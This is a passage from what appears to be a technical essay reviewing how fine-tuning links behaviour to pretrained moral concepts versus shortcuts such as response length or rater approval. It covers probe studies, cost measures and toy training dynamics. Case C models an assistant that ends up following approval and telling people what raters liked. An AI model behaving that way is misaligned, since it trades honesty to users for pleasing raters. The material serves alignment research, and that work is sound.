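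All 35 combinations of base model and concern showed some separation, so pretraining had evidently produced the directions before fine-tuning began. However, the lowest reported AUC was only 0.55, where AUC is the probability that a post with the property scores higher than one without it, and 0.5 is chance. Fine-tuning made the separation much more consistent across layers. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, morally labelled posts scored below the comparison level in 33% of layers, compared with 4% in the fine-tuned version.

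Probes do better on more controlled text. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six moral concerns on a small base model, OLMo-2 1B, using pairs of moral and neutral sentences matched for length, structure and topic. Every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer. But the test sets had only 8 to 16 sentences per concern, and even 16 correct out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

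The six directions also partly overlapped. Their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. This shared component appeared within the first few thousand steps of pretraining and might be the core of a general moral concept. But moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would distinguish a moral component from an emotional one.

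The directions in both studies mostly distinguish what a text is about, whereas a reward signal needs an ordering of better and worse, so they don't amount to value concepts. For example, a sentence about a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a patient's pain involves care whether or not she did the right thing. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas between two concerns and found that the two concerns' directions accounted for only about 12% of the dilemma direction. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the network represents the conflict rather than a verdict on it. This fits the view that networks represent the inputs to values more clearly than the values, but the probes only separated dilemmas from neutral text, so they could easily have missed a verdict.

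### From a readable direction to one the network uses

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, gives three reasons why a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the property. The probe may have found something that merely correlates with it, later layers may ignore it, and a flexible enough probe can succeed by exploiting noise. The OLMo-2 probes had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences each, so only their accuracy on new sentences counts as evidence. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because the same kind of probe scored 51% on the untrained network. Correlation is harder to exclude for a value concept, because a similar concept would pass the same test on any set of texts where the two agree.

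*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets a stricter standard, for questions about cause and effect. The readout must give the opposite answer when a minimal change to the question reverses the correct one, and control readouts must stay at chance. The gap between what the network encodes and what it answers is then

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{probe}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{out}}$$

where both accuracies come from the same questions. A comparable test for a value concept would need pairs in which one changed detail makes an answer bad while raters go on liking it.

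Researchers can also change the activations directly. Yu and colleagues steered all 14 models along their moral directions, and in 68 of 70 cases the answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the steering. This shows that the directions can influence what a model says about morality, but not that they govern how it treats a user. *BACH-V* (2026) found less uniform results for human values. The probes responded as predicted in every model tested, and steering changed judgements involving concrete material, but it had no significant effect in the purely abstract test.

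*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) compared the features a truth probe relies on with those that affect the model's answers. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to judge factual statements incorrectly. They then split its activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 that most affected the answer. Removing features on both lists flipped 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The study is small and covers one probe, whose direction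 as a whole did affect behaviour, but it suggests that much of what a probe reads has little to do with how the network produces its answer.

Work on refusals tests location more clearly. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined activations in three chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token before the reply. At the first position, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the second they grouped by whether the model would refuse. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, its activations at the first position still resembled those for other harmless requests, so the information needed for the right decision was present even though the refusal didn't reflect it.

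*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much moral content reaches the decision to refuse in OLMo-3-7B. The experiment copied activations between matched requests that called for opposite moral judgements. Copying only the 16 leading directions of moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgement but 24% of the effect on refusal. Refusal seemed to depend mainly on a narrower harm cue, most of which lay outside the moral directions. Activations varied at least as much along the moral directions as along ordinary ones, so a weak moral signal doesn't explain the gap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of copying reproduced 79% of the effect on judgement and 85% of the effect on refusal, so the broader moral content did reach that model's decision to refuse.

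The contrast is tentative. The OLMo-3 result rests on 42 matched pairs, the confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero, and the model refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test. If the contrast holds up, two networks with similar moral representations can differ in whether a basic decision such as refusing a request uses them.

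## Seven measures of how cheap a solution is

Even if a network has a value concept that its decisions can use, linking behaviour to that concept may not be the cheapest way to fit the reward. Premise 4 states that gradient descent ends at the weight change $\Delta\theta$ with the lowest cost $c(\Delta\theta)$, but it doesn't define $c$. There are at least seven candidate measures, which can rank the same solutions differently. Each matters only in some kinds of training.

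### Distance moved in weight space

The most literal candidate is the length of the total change:

$$c_{\text{dist}} = \|\Delta\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \Delta\theta_j^2}$$

If a model's output is linear in its weights, $f(x) = \theta \cdot \phi(x)$, premise 4 can be proved under this measure. With squared error as the loss, every gradient is a weighted sum of the training examples' vectors $\phi(x_i)$, so the total change in the weights is too. Any other change that fits the data exactly equals this one plus a vector orthogonal to every $\phi(x_i)$, which makes it longer. Gradient descent therefore ends at the solution nearest the starting weights.

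A large network isn't linear in its weights, but fine-tuning can change the weights so little that a linear approximation holds. Then $\phi(x)$ is the gradient of the output at the pretrained weights, and the neural tangent kernel describes all of training, not just a single step. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 14 language tasks. Training often matched the kernel description when they phrased the task as predicting a masked word. They wanted to explain fine-tuning on as few as a couple of dozen examples, so their result is limited evidence about long runs.

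The main weakness of distance is that it depends on how the weights are scaled, so a solution is nearest only relative to the scaling that pretraining happened to produce. Suppose a unit computes $v \cdot \max(0, ux)$ with $u = v = 1$. Doubling its output by changing $v$ takes a move of 1. A unit with $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$ computes the same function, but doubling its output this way takes a move of only 0.1. The scaling also affects training. The kernel is proportional to $u^2 + v^2$, which is 2 for the first unit and about 100 for the second, so gradient descent changes the second unit's output about 50 times as fast.

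In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) describes a related result for a one-dimensional version of the coin game. If the policy is linear, the encoding of the inputs determines whether training produces "move right" or "go to the coin", and the random initial weights make no difference. The question is open for non-linear networks of finite width, even with only two hidden units.

Developers can also penalize large weights directly through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In full fine-tuning, this pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values. But a low-rank adapter represents a change to the pretrained weights, so shrinking it pulls the network back towards them.

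### Rank and the number of free parameters

Another approach is to count how many numbers training has to set. For a single matrix the count might be the rank of $\Delta W$. For a whole network, researchers use the intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable parameters that is enough for the task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, estimated it by training a short vector $\theta^d$ of $d$ numbers and spreading it over all the weights with a fixed random projection $P$:

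$$d_{90} = \min\{\, d : M(\theta_0 + P\theta^d) \geq 0.9\, M_{\text{full}} \,\}$$

Here $M$ is the accuracy after training and $M_{\text{full}}$ is the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning reaches. RoBERTa-Large, which has several hundred million weights, needed 207 free parameters to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model and found that its intrinsic dimension on six tasks kept falling during pretraining, although pretraining never used those tasks. These results are good evidence for the general form of premise 2, that a pretrained network can learn many tasks through a change with few free parameters.

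Later work has trained even fewer parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on school maths problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning. The gain partly depends on the test set-up, because the untrained model scored 88% in another of their comparisons.

A low intrinsic dimension, like a low rank, doesn't show which feature the network used. Suppose a fully fine-tuned reward model agrees with raters on 70% of pairs. Then $d_{90}$ is the number of dimensions needed to reach 90% of that, or 63%, which a model could reach in some open preference datasets by always choosing the longer response. In that case, $d_{90}$ could be measuring how many dimensions it takes to learn the length shortcut.

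The number of parameters changed affects the outcome when developers limit it, for instance with a low-rank adapter, but ordinary training doesn't seem to minimise it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made full-rank changes to the weights. Earlier work had reported that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this result to a number format too coarse to record small updates. When they used a finer format, the result disappeared and performance stayed the same.

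### Speed at the start of training

A short training run can only learn what lowers the loss quickly. In very small steps, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. For squared error, the same rate can be written with the kernel:

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = \|\nabla_\theta L\|^2 = r^\top K r$$

where $r$ lists the model's current errors and $K$ the kernel values for every pair of training examples. Dividing by $\|r\|^2$ and by the largest eigenvalue of $K$ gives a number between 0 and 1, the alignment of the errors with the kernel. It is high when the errors follow a pattern that the network can change easily.

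A concept can be short to describe and still slow to learn. In the earlier reward model, the value concept differs by 0.02 between two responses and length differs by 2. If the value concept favours the chosen response in 90% of pairs and length does so in 60%, their average differences in favour of the chosen response are 0.016 and 0.4. With both weights at zero, the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss for each weight is half that average, which is 0.008 for the value concept and 0.2 for length. Gradient descent lowers the loss at a rate proportional to the square of the slope, so learning from length initially lowers it 625 times as fast.

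The value concept is still a much better predictor. On its own it can reduce the loss to 0.33, while length alone can only reduce it to 0.67, barely below the 0.69 of a coin toss. But reaching those losses takes a weight of 110 on the value concept and only 0.2 on length. If the weights kept changing at their initial rates, the one on length would reach its target after about one unit of training time, and the one on the value concept after nearly 14,000. Adam, a widely used optimiser, makes the steps for different weights roughly equal in size, but the value concept's weight would still have to move over 500 times as far.

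The two links have equally short descriptions. In a network with 16,384 features, 14 bits are enough to identify one feature, and 10 more could give its weight. The value concept is slow here only because its feature is weak.

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found this kind of preference in trained networks. When several features predicted the label, networks favoured the one that was easiest to decode before training, sometimes over a more predictive one. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to reinforcement learning. It builds on earlier evidence that a feature's influence can be predicted from how easily it can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain for it.

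Initial speed determines the outcome of short runs and runs that developers stop early. It measures only the slope at the starting point, so it doesn't indicate where a longer run will end.

### Whether gradient descent prefers general circuits

Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, argued that gradient descent favors general circuits, where a circuit is a part of the network that carries out one computation. He defined a circuit's generality as the number of training examples on which it gives the right output. Training on each of those examples strengthens the circuit. If a circuit works on only one example, training on the others gradually degrades it. Shallow circuits may form first because they are easier to form, but Pope expected general ones to replace them as training continues.

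His main evidence was grokking, in which small networks trained on modular arithmetic memorise their training examples and much later start to solve new ones too. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, preferred the explanation that the network finds the general circuit all at once, but then strengthens it slowly because memorisation has left hardly any gradient. If so, a much higher learning rate should speed up the change once it has begun.

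Tom Lieberum tried this. On modular addition, a tenfold increase seemed to shorten the change from 1,700 steps to about 150. On a harder task with permutations, no increase helped, and on modular division a fivefold increase at that point destroyed the network's progress. In Pope's own runs, a tenfold increase prevented the network from learning the general solution, while a fiftyfold increase sped it up. Shah concluded that his prediction had failed, but the erratic results don't clearly support Pope either.

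A shallow circuit that works is also hard to remove, because the network would have to lose accuracy before it could gain any. *One important step in replacing shallow circuits with general circuits*, a reply to Pope, compares the problem to metals, which rarely turn into one large crystal even when that would lower their energy. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* describes gradient descent as a greedy search that keeps adding whatever lowers the loss next, so the result is often a collection of shallow circuits. In one of its experiments, each image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern that carried the same label, and the network learned to read both, although either would have been enough.

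Under Pope's hypothesis, the preference for general circuits favours the value concept over length, because the value concept predicts 90% of the labels in the example and length predicts only 60%. By his definition, a circuit that also predicts the raters' mistakes is more general than either. If such a circuit predicted 95% of the labels, the same preference would eventually favour it over the value concept.

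### Description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify the weight change to someone who already has the pretrained network. Its ideal form is the Kolmogorov complexity $K(h)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs the change $h$. A learner that favours short descriptions gives each change a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K(h)}$, so each extra bit halves that probability. No algorithm can compute $K(h)$ in general, so researchers compress the change with a fixed method and use the compressed length in bits, $C(h)$, instead.

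Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use $C(h)$ to bound how far performance can drop on new prompts. For rewards between 0 and 1, $m$ training prompts and $n$ responses to each, the following holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$R(h) \geq \hat R(h) - \Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + 2\ln C(h) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

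where $\hat R$ is the average reward in training and $R$ the expected reward on new prompts of the same kind. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits. With 7,500 prompts, 100 responses to each and 95% confidence, the drop is then at most about 11 percentage points. An uncompressed adapter with 3 million such numbers gives a limit of about 52, which is useless for a reward that can't exceed 1.

The bound holds however training found the change, so it doesn't imply that gradient descent favors short descriptions, and the experiment suggests that it doesn't. Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher model without tight limits on its size, then trained a very small adapter to imitate it. The adapter earned about 10% more reward than one of the same size trained directly by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. A short solution therefore existed, but training on the ordinary reward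 signal was a poor way to find it.

Counting bits does support the case for reuse in another way. Morris and colleagues point out that a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per response. A preference label also supplies at most one bit, so a reward model trained on 50,000 pairs receives no more than 50,000 bits from its labels, and fewer if the labels are predictable. Anything more detailed has to come from pretraining or from the way the network learns. The labels alone are therefore unlikely to be able to specify an elaborate new account of human values, although they could easily specify a dependence on response length.

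The number of bits needed to describe a solution depends on the code. If the code assigns short names to a network's existing features, a weak feature takes no more bits than a strong one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures something closer to the effort of learning, which is how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the network's representations. This total includes the bits for the probe or for the data needed to train it, so a property that takes many examples to extract has a long description even if a probe can eventually read it perfectly.

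### The volume of good weights

Singular learning theory measures simplicity by how many weight settings produce nearly the same fit. It assumes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior probability $\varphi(w)$ for every setting of the weights and updates it on $n$ examples. The share of the final probability that goes to a region $U$ of weight space is proportional to $e^{-F_n(U)}$, where $F_n$ is the free energy:

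$$F_n(U) = -\log \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; nL + \lambda \log n$$

Here $L$ is the lowest loss in the region. The volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of $L$ is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, so the learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how quickly that volume shrinks as $\varepsilon$ decreases. Halving $\varepsilon$ divides the volume by about a million if $\lambda = 20$, and by about $10^{36}$ if $\lambda = 120$.

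For an ordinary statistical model with $d$ parameters and a single best setting, $\lambda = d/2$. Neural networks usually have curves or surfaces of equally good settings, which makes $\lambda$ smaller. Levine gives the example of a loss $a^2b^2$, which is zero whenever either weight is zero. It has two parameters, but its $\lambda$ is ½ instead of 1. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives a fuller formula, which includes a small correction for how these sets of solutions cross.

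Because the loss is multiplied by $n$ and $\lambda$ only by $\log n$, more data can reverse the ranking of two solutions. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and $\lambda = 20$, and solution B has a loss of 0.09 and $\lambda = 120$. Their free energies are equal when

$$0.10\,n + 20\ln n = 0.09\,n + 120\ln n \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = 10{,}000 \ln n \approx 117{,}000$$

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred |
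|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,184 | 2,005 | A |
| 50,000 | 5,216 | 5,798 | A |
| 117,000 | about 11,930 | about 11,930 | neither |
| 200,000 | 20,244 | 19,465 | B |

The switch from A to B is abrupt. If we ignore the terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows, the odds are about 4 million to one for A at 115,000 examples and nearly 200,000 to one for B at 118,000. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) calls such reversals phase transitions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) confirmed in a small network that more data favours regions with lower loss and higher complexity. If A is the link to the value concept and B is a detailed model of the raters, Wentworth's window ends at about 117,000 labels.

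In the earlier example with the weak value concept, volume and speed favor different solutions. Linking to the value concept takes one weight, as does linking to length, so $\lambda$ is the same for both. The value concept needs a weight of 110, which is far in the tail if the prior is a normal distribution of width 1 around the starting weights, but its better fit gives it the larger share of the posterior after a few hundred pairs. Gradient descent on the same pairs would take thousands of times as long to learn the value concept as to learn length.

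Real training isn't Bayesian. If the right amount of random noise is added to every gradient step, the weights eventually sample the Bayesian distribution, so volume should matter most in long, noisy training. But the randomness in ordinary training comes from picking batches of examples and doesn't have the form this result requires, so Levine treats the connection as an open problem. Local versions of the theory are already useful, though. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines $\lambda$ for the particular solution a network has reached. Wang and colleagues used a distribution around the weights of a 9-billion-parameter reward model to work out which preference pairs made it favour style over substance.

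According to *Patterning* (2026), $\lambda$ determines which algorithm the Bayesian learner favours among those with equal loss. Levine points out that the theory doesn't guarantee that this algorithm is the intended one, because a shortcut could be simpler in the sense of having a smaller $\lambda$.

### KL divergence from the starting policy

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning explicitly discourages divergence from the starting policy, measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that training favors a small divergence even without the penalty, because a model that learns from its own responses only reweights responses that were already fairly likely. They prove that for a pass-or-fail reward, this leads to the fully rewarded policy with the smallest divergence from the starting policy. This is premise 4 with KL divergence as the measure. The proof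 assumes a finite set of outputs and a convex family of policies, but the policies a neural network can represent don't generally form a convex family.

The smallest divergence has a simple value. If a fraction $p$ of the starting model's responses to a prompt would earn the reward, the nearest fully rewarded policy keeps those responses in their original proportions and drops the rest. Each remaining probability grows by a factor of $1/p$, so

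$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\dagger \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log \frac{1}{p}$$

Suppose 8% of the starting policy's responses are good and earn the reward, and another 2% are merely long and earn it too. A policy that gives only good responses has a KL divergence from the starting policy of $\log(1/0.08) = 2.5$, and one that gives only merely long responses has a divergence of 3.9. The smallest divergence for a policy that always earns the reward is 2.3, and that policy gives merely long responses 20% of the time. So the solution closest to the starting policy fits the reward perfectly without relying only on the value concept.

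Supervised fine-tuning has no such tendency, since it moves the model towards whatever responses the developers supply, even ones the model was unlikely to produce. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as minimising KL divergence from the best policy in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning forgot less in the experiments, although this description alone would suggest that it forgets more, because it shifts probability quickly from one kind of answer to another. A simulation with normal distributions suggests that which method forgets more depends on whether the starting policy has one main kind of answer or several.

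KL divergence covers only the prompts where it is measured, so two networks with the same divergence there can behave differently on other prompts. *TMS* (2026) proves that a model's average score on other prompts can change by at most the average of $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, if the score runs from 0 to 1. But this bound uses the divergence on those other prompts. A value of 0.02 there limits the change to 20 percentage points, and a value above 0.5 gives no limit.

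### Computation at run time

Solutions also differ in how much work they require each time the network produces an answer. One way to include this is to add the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

$$Kt(h) = \min_p \big(|p| + \log_2 t(p)\big)$$

where $p$ is a program that computes $h$ in $t(p)$ steps. Under this measure, a 30-bit program that takes two steps costs 31 and beats a 20-bit program that takes a million, which costs about 40. AI researchers call a preference for programs that run quickly a speed prior.

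A transformer of fixed size performs nearly the same number of operations for every token whether or not it uses a particular feature, so ordinary training does not penalize computation within a token. The number of layers does limit how many steps can run in sequence. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* compares the greediness of gradient descent to a speed prior that favours shallow programs, because both favour many simple parallel computations over a long chain.

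Run time matters when developers penalise long responses or cut off a model's reasoning after a certain number of tokens. Using a concept that the network computes anyway adds almost no run time, whereas working out a judgement in writing takes more tokens. However, a solution that runs quickly can be easy or hard to learn.

### Which measures predict the effects of fine-tuning

Researchers have compared several of these measures as predictors of forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a network learns a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained a small network on images of digits and clothing and then trained it to tell odd digits from even ones. They looked for the measure that best predicted the decline in recognising clothing:

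| Measure of change | Share of the variation in forgetting it explains ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting model relative to trained model | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained model relative to starting model | 0.93 |
| Distance in weights, adjusted for their effect on old-task outputs | 0.58 |
| Distance in activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the set of correct labels closest to the starting model, the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This supports their view that KL divergence from the starting model matters more for forgetting than the training method does. In language models, KL divergence still explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

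Later results are less uniform. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL divergence and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six runs per combination of model and task. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) suggests that it matters which inputs are used to measure change. Changes in a network's activations on an old task's inputs had a rank correlation of 0.85 with forgetting, while changes on generic text did not track it closely. In one comparison, the method that changed activations on generic text the least caused more forgetting than a method that changed them five times as much.

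*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) is more relevant to the question of values. In two model families, a larger KL penalty during supervised fine-tuning generally reduced unwanted changes in measures of alignment. This is evidence that staying near the starting policy preserves behaviour a model already has. These studies didn't test which of several concepts a network uses when all of them fit a new reward, so a measure that predicts forgetting well could still be bad at predicting which concept the network uses.

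### The seven measures applied to three solutions

The table compares a link to the value concept, a link to response length, and a new rule that needs features the network doesn't yet have. It assumes the value concept is readable but weak, as in the worked example. The entries follow from the definitions and the invented figures above.

| Measure | Value concept | Response length | Newly built rule |
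|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in weight space | Large for a weak feature (a weight of 110), small for a strong one | Small (a weight of 0.2) | Probably large, since several layers have to change |
| Rank or free parameters | Few; rank one may be enough | Few; rank one may be enough | More, because training also has to set the new features |
| Speed at the start | Slow | 625 times as fast as the value concept | Usually slowest, since the parts help little until they work together |
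| Description length | About 24 bits | About 24 bits | Much longer, and limited by what the labels can specify |
| Volume of good weights | Low $\lambda$ and a good fit; ahead of length after a few hundred pairs | Low $\lambda$ but a poor fit; ahead only with very little data | High $\lambda$; ahead only with a lower loss and enough data |
| KL divergence from the start | 2.5 for good responses only | 3.9 for padded responses only; 2.3 for the cheapest mixture | Depends on how likely its responses were at the start, however it works inside |
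| Computation at run time | Almost nothing extra if the network already computes the concept | Little extra per token, but longer responses | Extra layers of computation or extra reasoning tokens |

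## How gradient descent divides credit between concepts that fit the same labels

Gradient descent can form links to the value concept and to response length at the same time, with each supplying part of the output. In a model with two or three features, which is small enough to solve exactly, each feature's share depends on how strong it is, how often it matches the labels and when training stops.

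### The model

Each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, for instance for whether raters preferred the first or the second response in a pair. Pretraining has left several features in the network. Feature $i$ points to one of the two labels, $x_i = \pm 1$, and its activation is $a_i x_i$, where $a_i$ is its strength. Training adjusts only the weights $w_i$ that read the features, and these start at zero. The output is

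$$f = \sum_i w_i a_i x_i = \sum_i c_i x_i, \qquad c_i = a_i w_i$$

and the loss is $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2]$. In very small steps, gradient descent changes $w_i$ at the rate $a_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_i(y-f)]$. Multiplying by $a_i$ gives the rate for the contribution $c_i$:

$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = a_i^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[x_i(y-f)\big]$$

A feature's strength counts twice because a stronger feature produces a larger gradient for its weight, and each unit of that weight changes the output more. The expectation measures how much of the remaining error the feature could explain. Time $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so at a learning rate of 0.001, one unit is 1,000 steps. A feature that matches a share $p$ of the labels has $\mathbb{E}[x_i y] = 2p - 1$. If two features predict opposite labels for an input, the output takes the sign of the one with the larger contribution.

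### Case A: both concepts always match the label

Suppose the value concept has strength 1, response length has strength 3, and both match every label. Then

$$\frac{dc_v}{dt} = 1 - c_v - c_s, \qquad \frac{dc_s}{dt} = 9\,(1 - c_v - c_s)$$

where $v$ stands for the value concept and $s$ for the shortcut. The shortcut's contribution is always nine times as large. The sum of the two is $1 - e^{-10t}$, so training ends with 10% of the credit on the value concept and 90% on length. On a new pair where the shorter response is better, the output is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, and length decides every time. A 10% share of the credit therefore buys the value concept no say at all when the two conflict.

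The final weights are 0.1 and 0.3, a distance of 0.32 from the start, which is the shortest that fits the labels. Premise 4, that gradient descent ends at the smallest change, is exactly true here if change is measured as distance, but the trained model still relies mostly on the shortcut. The Bradley-Terry loss would give the same ratio of weights, since both features match every label and so receive the same error signal.

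Without length, the value concept's contribution would rise to 1. Length removes the error so quickly that the value concept receives only a tenth of the push needed to reach that level. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described a case where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an example in which a two-layer network with 500 hidden units learns to separate two classes of points on a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal axis alone could separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser didn't change this.

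### Case B: the shortcut matches 80% of the labels

Now let the value concept match every label while length matches only 80%. The correlation of length with the label, and with the value concept, is $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$, so

$$\frac{dc_v}{dt} = 1 - c_v - 0.6\,c_s, \qquad \frac{dc_s}{dt} = 9\,(0.6 - 0.6\,c_v - c_s)$$

At the start length grows at a rate of 5.4 and the value concept at 1. The solution is a sum of two exponentials:

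$$c_v = 1 - 0.956\,e^{-0.614t} - 0.044\,e^{-9.386t}, \qquad c_s = 0.616\,\big(e^{-0.614t} - e^{-9.386t}\big)$$

The contribution from length peaks at 0.48 when $t = 0.31$. At $t = 0.5$ it is 0.45, while the contribution from the value concept is 0.30, and the two are equal at about $t = 0.74$. By $t = 3$ the value concept contributes 0.85 and length 0.10, and the contribution from length eventually falls to zero. Both contributions change smoothly throughout, but training accuracy stays at 80% until $t = 0.74$ and then jumps to 100%.

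*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar result for the early phase of training in a more realistic model. The network learns the shortcut faster if $\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$, where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature on the paper's scale. The corresponding condition here is $9 \times 0.6 > 1$.

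How long the shortcut leads depends surprisingly little on its strength, once it is much the stronger feature. It settles quickly at the best fit available to it, $c_s = m(1 - c_v)$, where $m$ is its correlation with the label. From then on the slower feature, of strength $a$, closes the remaining gap at the rate $a^2(1-m^2)$, and it takes the lead at about

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(1+m)}{a^2\,(1 - m^2)}$$

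In Case B this gives 0.73. If length matched 99% of the labels, it would lead until about $t = 16$. If the value concept's strength were 0.1, the original figure would be a hundred times as large. A developer who wants the value concept to overtake length sooner therefore gains more from adding pairs in which length and quality disagree than from moderately reducing length's strength.

### Case C: the labels follow approval

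Suppose instead that the labels record what raters approve of. The approval concept matches all of them but has a strength of only 0.3, while the value concept has strength 1 and matches 90%. This is Case B with the value concept in the position of the shortcut:

$$\frac{dc_v}{dt} = 0.8 - c_v - 0.8\,c_a, \qquad \frac{dc_a}{dt} = 0.09\,(1 - c_a - 0.8\,c_v)$$

The value concept grows almost nine times as fast at first. At $t = 3$ it has 0.68, close to its peak, while approval has 0.14. It then declines very slowly, and approval overtakes it at $t = 17.7$. At $t = 100$ the value concept has 0.04 and approval has 0.96, and in the limit approval gets all the credit. An assistant trained until $t = 10$ would follow the value concept whenever the two conflicted, but one trained until $t = 100$ would follow approval and tell people what the raters liked.

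Case C reproduces the far edge of the window in *Alignment By Default*, where the label process displaces human values. Adding length, with strength 3 and a match of 80%, produces the near edge, before which a cruder feature leads. If length and the value concept make their mistakes independently, the contributions develop as follows:

| Time $t$ | Response length | Value concept | Approval concept |
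|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 18.6 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

The value concept contributes the most from about $t = 1.2$ to $t = 18.6$. From $t = 1.4$ to $t = 11.8$, it contributes more than length and approval combined.

These advantages are in training time, whereas Wentworth's concern the data. The model also has an equivalent for data. In a set of 20 pairs, there is a 12% chance that the value concept and approval never disagree. If they never disagree, training ends as in Case A, with 92% of the credit on the value concept and 8% on approval, and further training on those pairs doesn't change the split.

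With unlimited data, flipping a fixed share of the labels at random shrinks all the contributions by the same factor and doesn't change when approval overtakes the value concept. Such noise protects the value concept only when data are scarce. For example, if 40% of the labels are flipped in datasets of 200 pairs, 20 of them in conflict, then in about a quarter of the datasets approval matches the label on at most half of the conflicting pairs, so the labels give no reason to prefer it.

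The window also depends on approval being weak. If its strength were above 0.89, approval would grow faster than the value concept from the first step. If the value concept agreed with 99% of the labels instead of 90%, its lead would last until about $t = 183$, so better raters would lengthen the window but not make it permanent.

### Experiments on predictivity and availability

Experimenters usually distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract and use it. This distinction helped explain a puzzle about BERT, an early language model from Google. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", even though probes could recover who did what to whom from its representations more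 than 90% of the time. In the training data, 90% of the examples with this kind of word overlap were labeled "entailment", so overlap predicted the label well.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether availability accounts for such failures in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They fine-tuned several pretrained models to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 20 artificial datasets. Each dataset paired a grammar rule with a shortcut, such as sentence length or the presence of a certain word. They measured availability by description length, as defined by Voita and Titov. They then added examples in which the shortcut appeared without the rule and recorded the smallest share of these at which the model followed the rule almost perfectly.

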